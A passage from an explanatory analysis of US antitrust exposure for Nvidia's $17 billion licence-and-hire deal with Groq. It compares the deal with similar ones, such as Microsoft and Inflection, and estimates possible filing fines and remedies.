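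Neither point is very strong. Rule 801.90 is about the companies' purpose when they made the deal, and an investment eight months later is weak evidence of that purpose. Groq's growing dependence could matter more under section 7, which is about competition. Section 7 also covers buying "any part" of a company's shares, so the government could in principle challenge the investment separately, but a stake this small in a company that no longer designs its own new chips would be an odd target.

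### What happened after similar deals?

| Deal | Date | Terms | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million for access to its models, most staff hired | FTC investigation; cleared in Britain |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Licence, co-founders hired | Justice Department investigation, still open in February 2026 |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica | September 2025 | More than $900 million, licence, chief executive hired | No inquiry known |
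| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion, licence, about 90% of staff reportedly hired | Justice Department investigation |
| Nvidia and Poolside | By September 2026 | $6 billion, licence, 109 staff hired | No inquiry known |

The US investigations of Microsoft and Google both looked at whether the companies had arranged their deals to avoid review. The senators mentioned no fine or court order in either case in their February letter. They were pressing for tougher enforcement and would surely have cited one if it existed, so there was probably none by then.

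In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its work together amounted to a merger, but allowed it because Inflection wasn't a strong competitor. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped the matter after the countries that had referred it withdrew their requests. The Next Web therefore seems too doubtful that European merger rules cover a licence followed by hiring.

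The British decision doesn't bind American officials, but it shows how they might look at the Groq deal as a whole. It also shows that calling such a deal a merger isn't enough, because the government would still have to show that losing Groq as a chip designer harms competition. The government could argue that Groq mattered more in inference chips than Inflection did in chatbots.

### What could the government realistically do?

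The maximum fine for failing to file was $53,088 a day in early 2026, according to Steptoe & Johnson, with a small rise for inflation due. Counting from the announcement on 24 December 2025 to 6 December 2026, that comes to:

347 days × $53,088 = about $18.4 million

The fine would equal about 21 minutes of Nvidia's revenue and roughly 0.1% of the deal's cost, so it would do little to discourage another deal like it.

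Settlements can be even smaller. The FTC accused Canon and Toshiba of using a specially created company to delay reporting Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business. Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million, and Canon kept the business.

Sellers have to file too, as Toshiba's payment shows, so Groq could face its own fine of up to $18.4 million, about 5% of the August round. Whether the new Groq LLC would have to pay it, or only the old Groq Inc., depends on how the owners moved the business from one to the other.

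Undoing the deal would be much harder. A court could cancel the licence, but it can't order hundreds of engineers to go back to Groq, and much of Nvidia's money was meant for Groq's former shareholders. Cancelling the licence could also stop production of the LPX racks that Groq wants to install. According to Reuters, the New York Times reported that the department is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

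In a section 7 case, the government could seek a remedy in between, such as an order making Nvidia license its improved LPU designs to other chip companies, which would restore some of the competition that Groq can no longer provide. It could also ask that Nvidia give notice before its next licence-and-hire deal, whatever form the deal takes. Either remedy would affect Nvidia more than the fine, but the government would first have to win the case or persuade Nvidia to settle.
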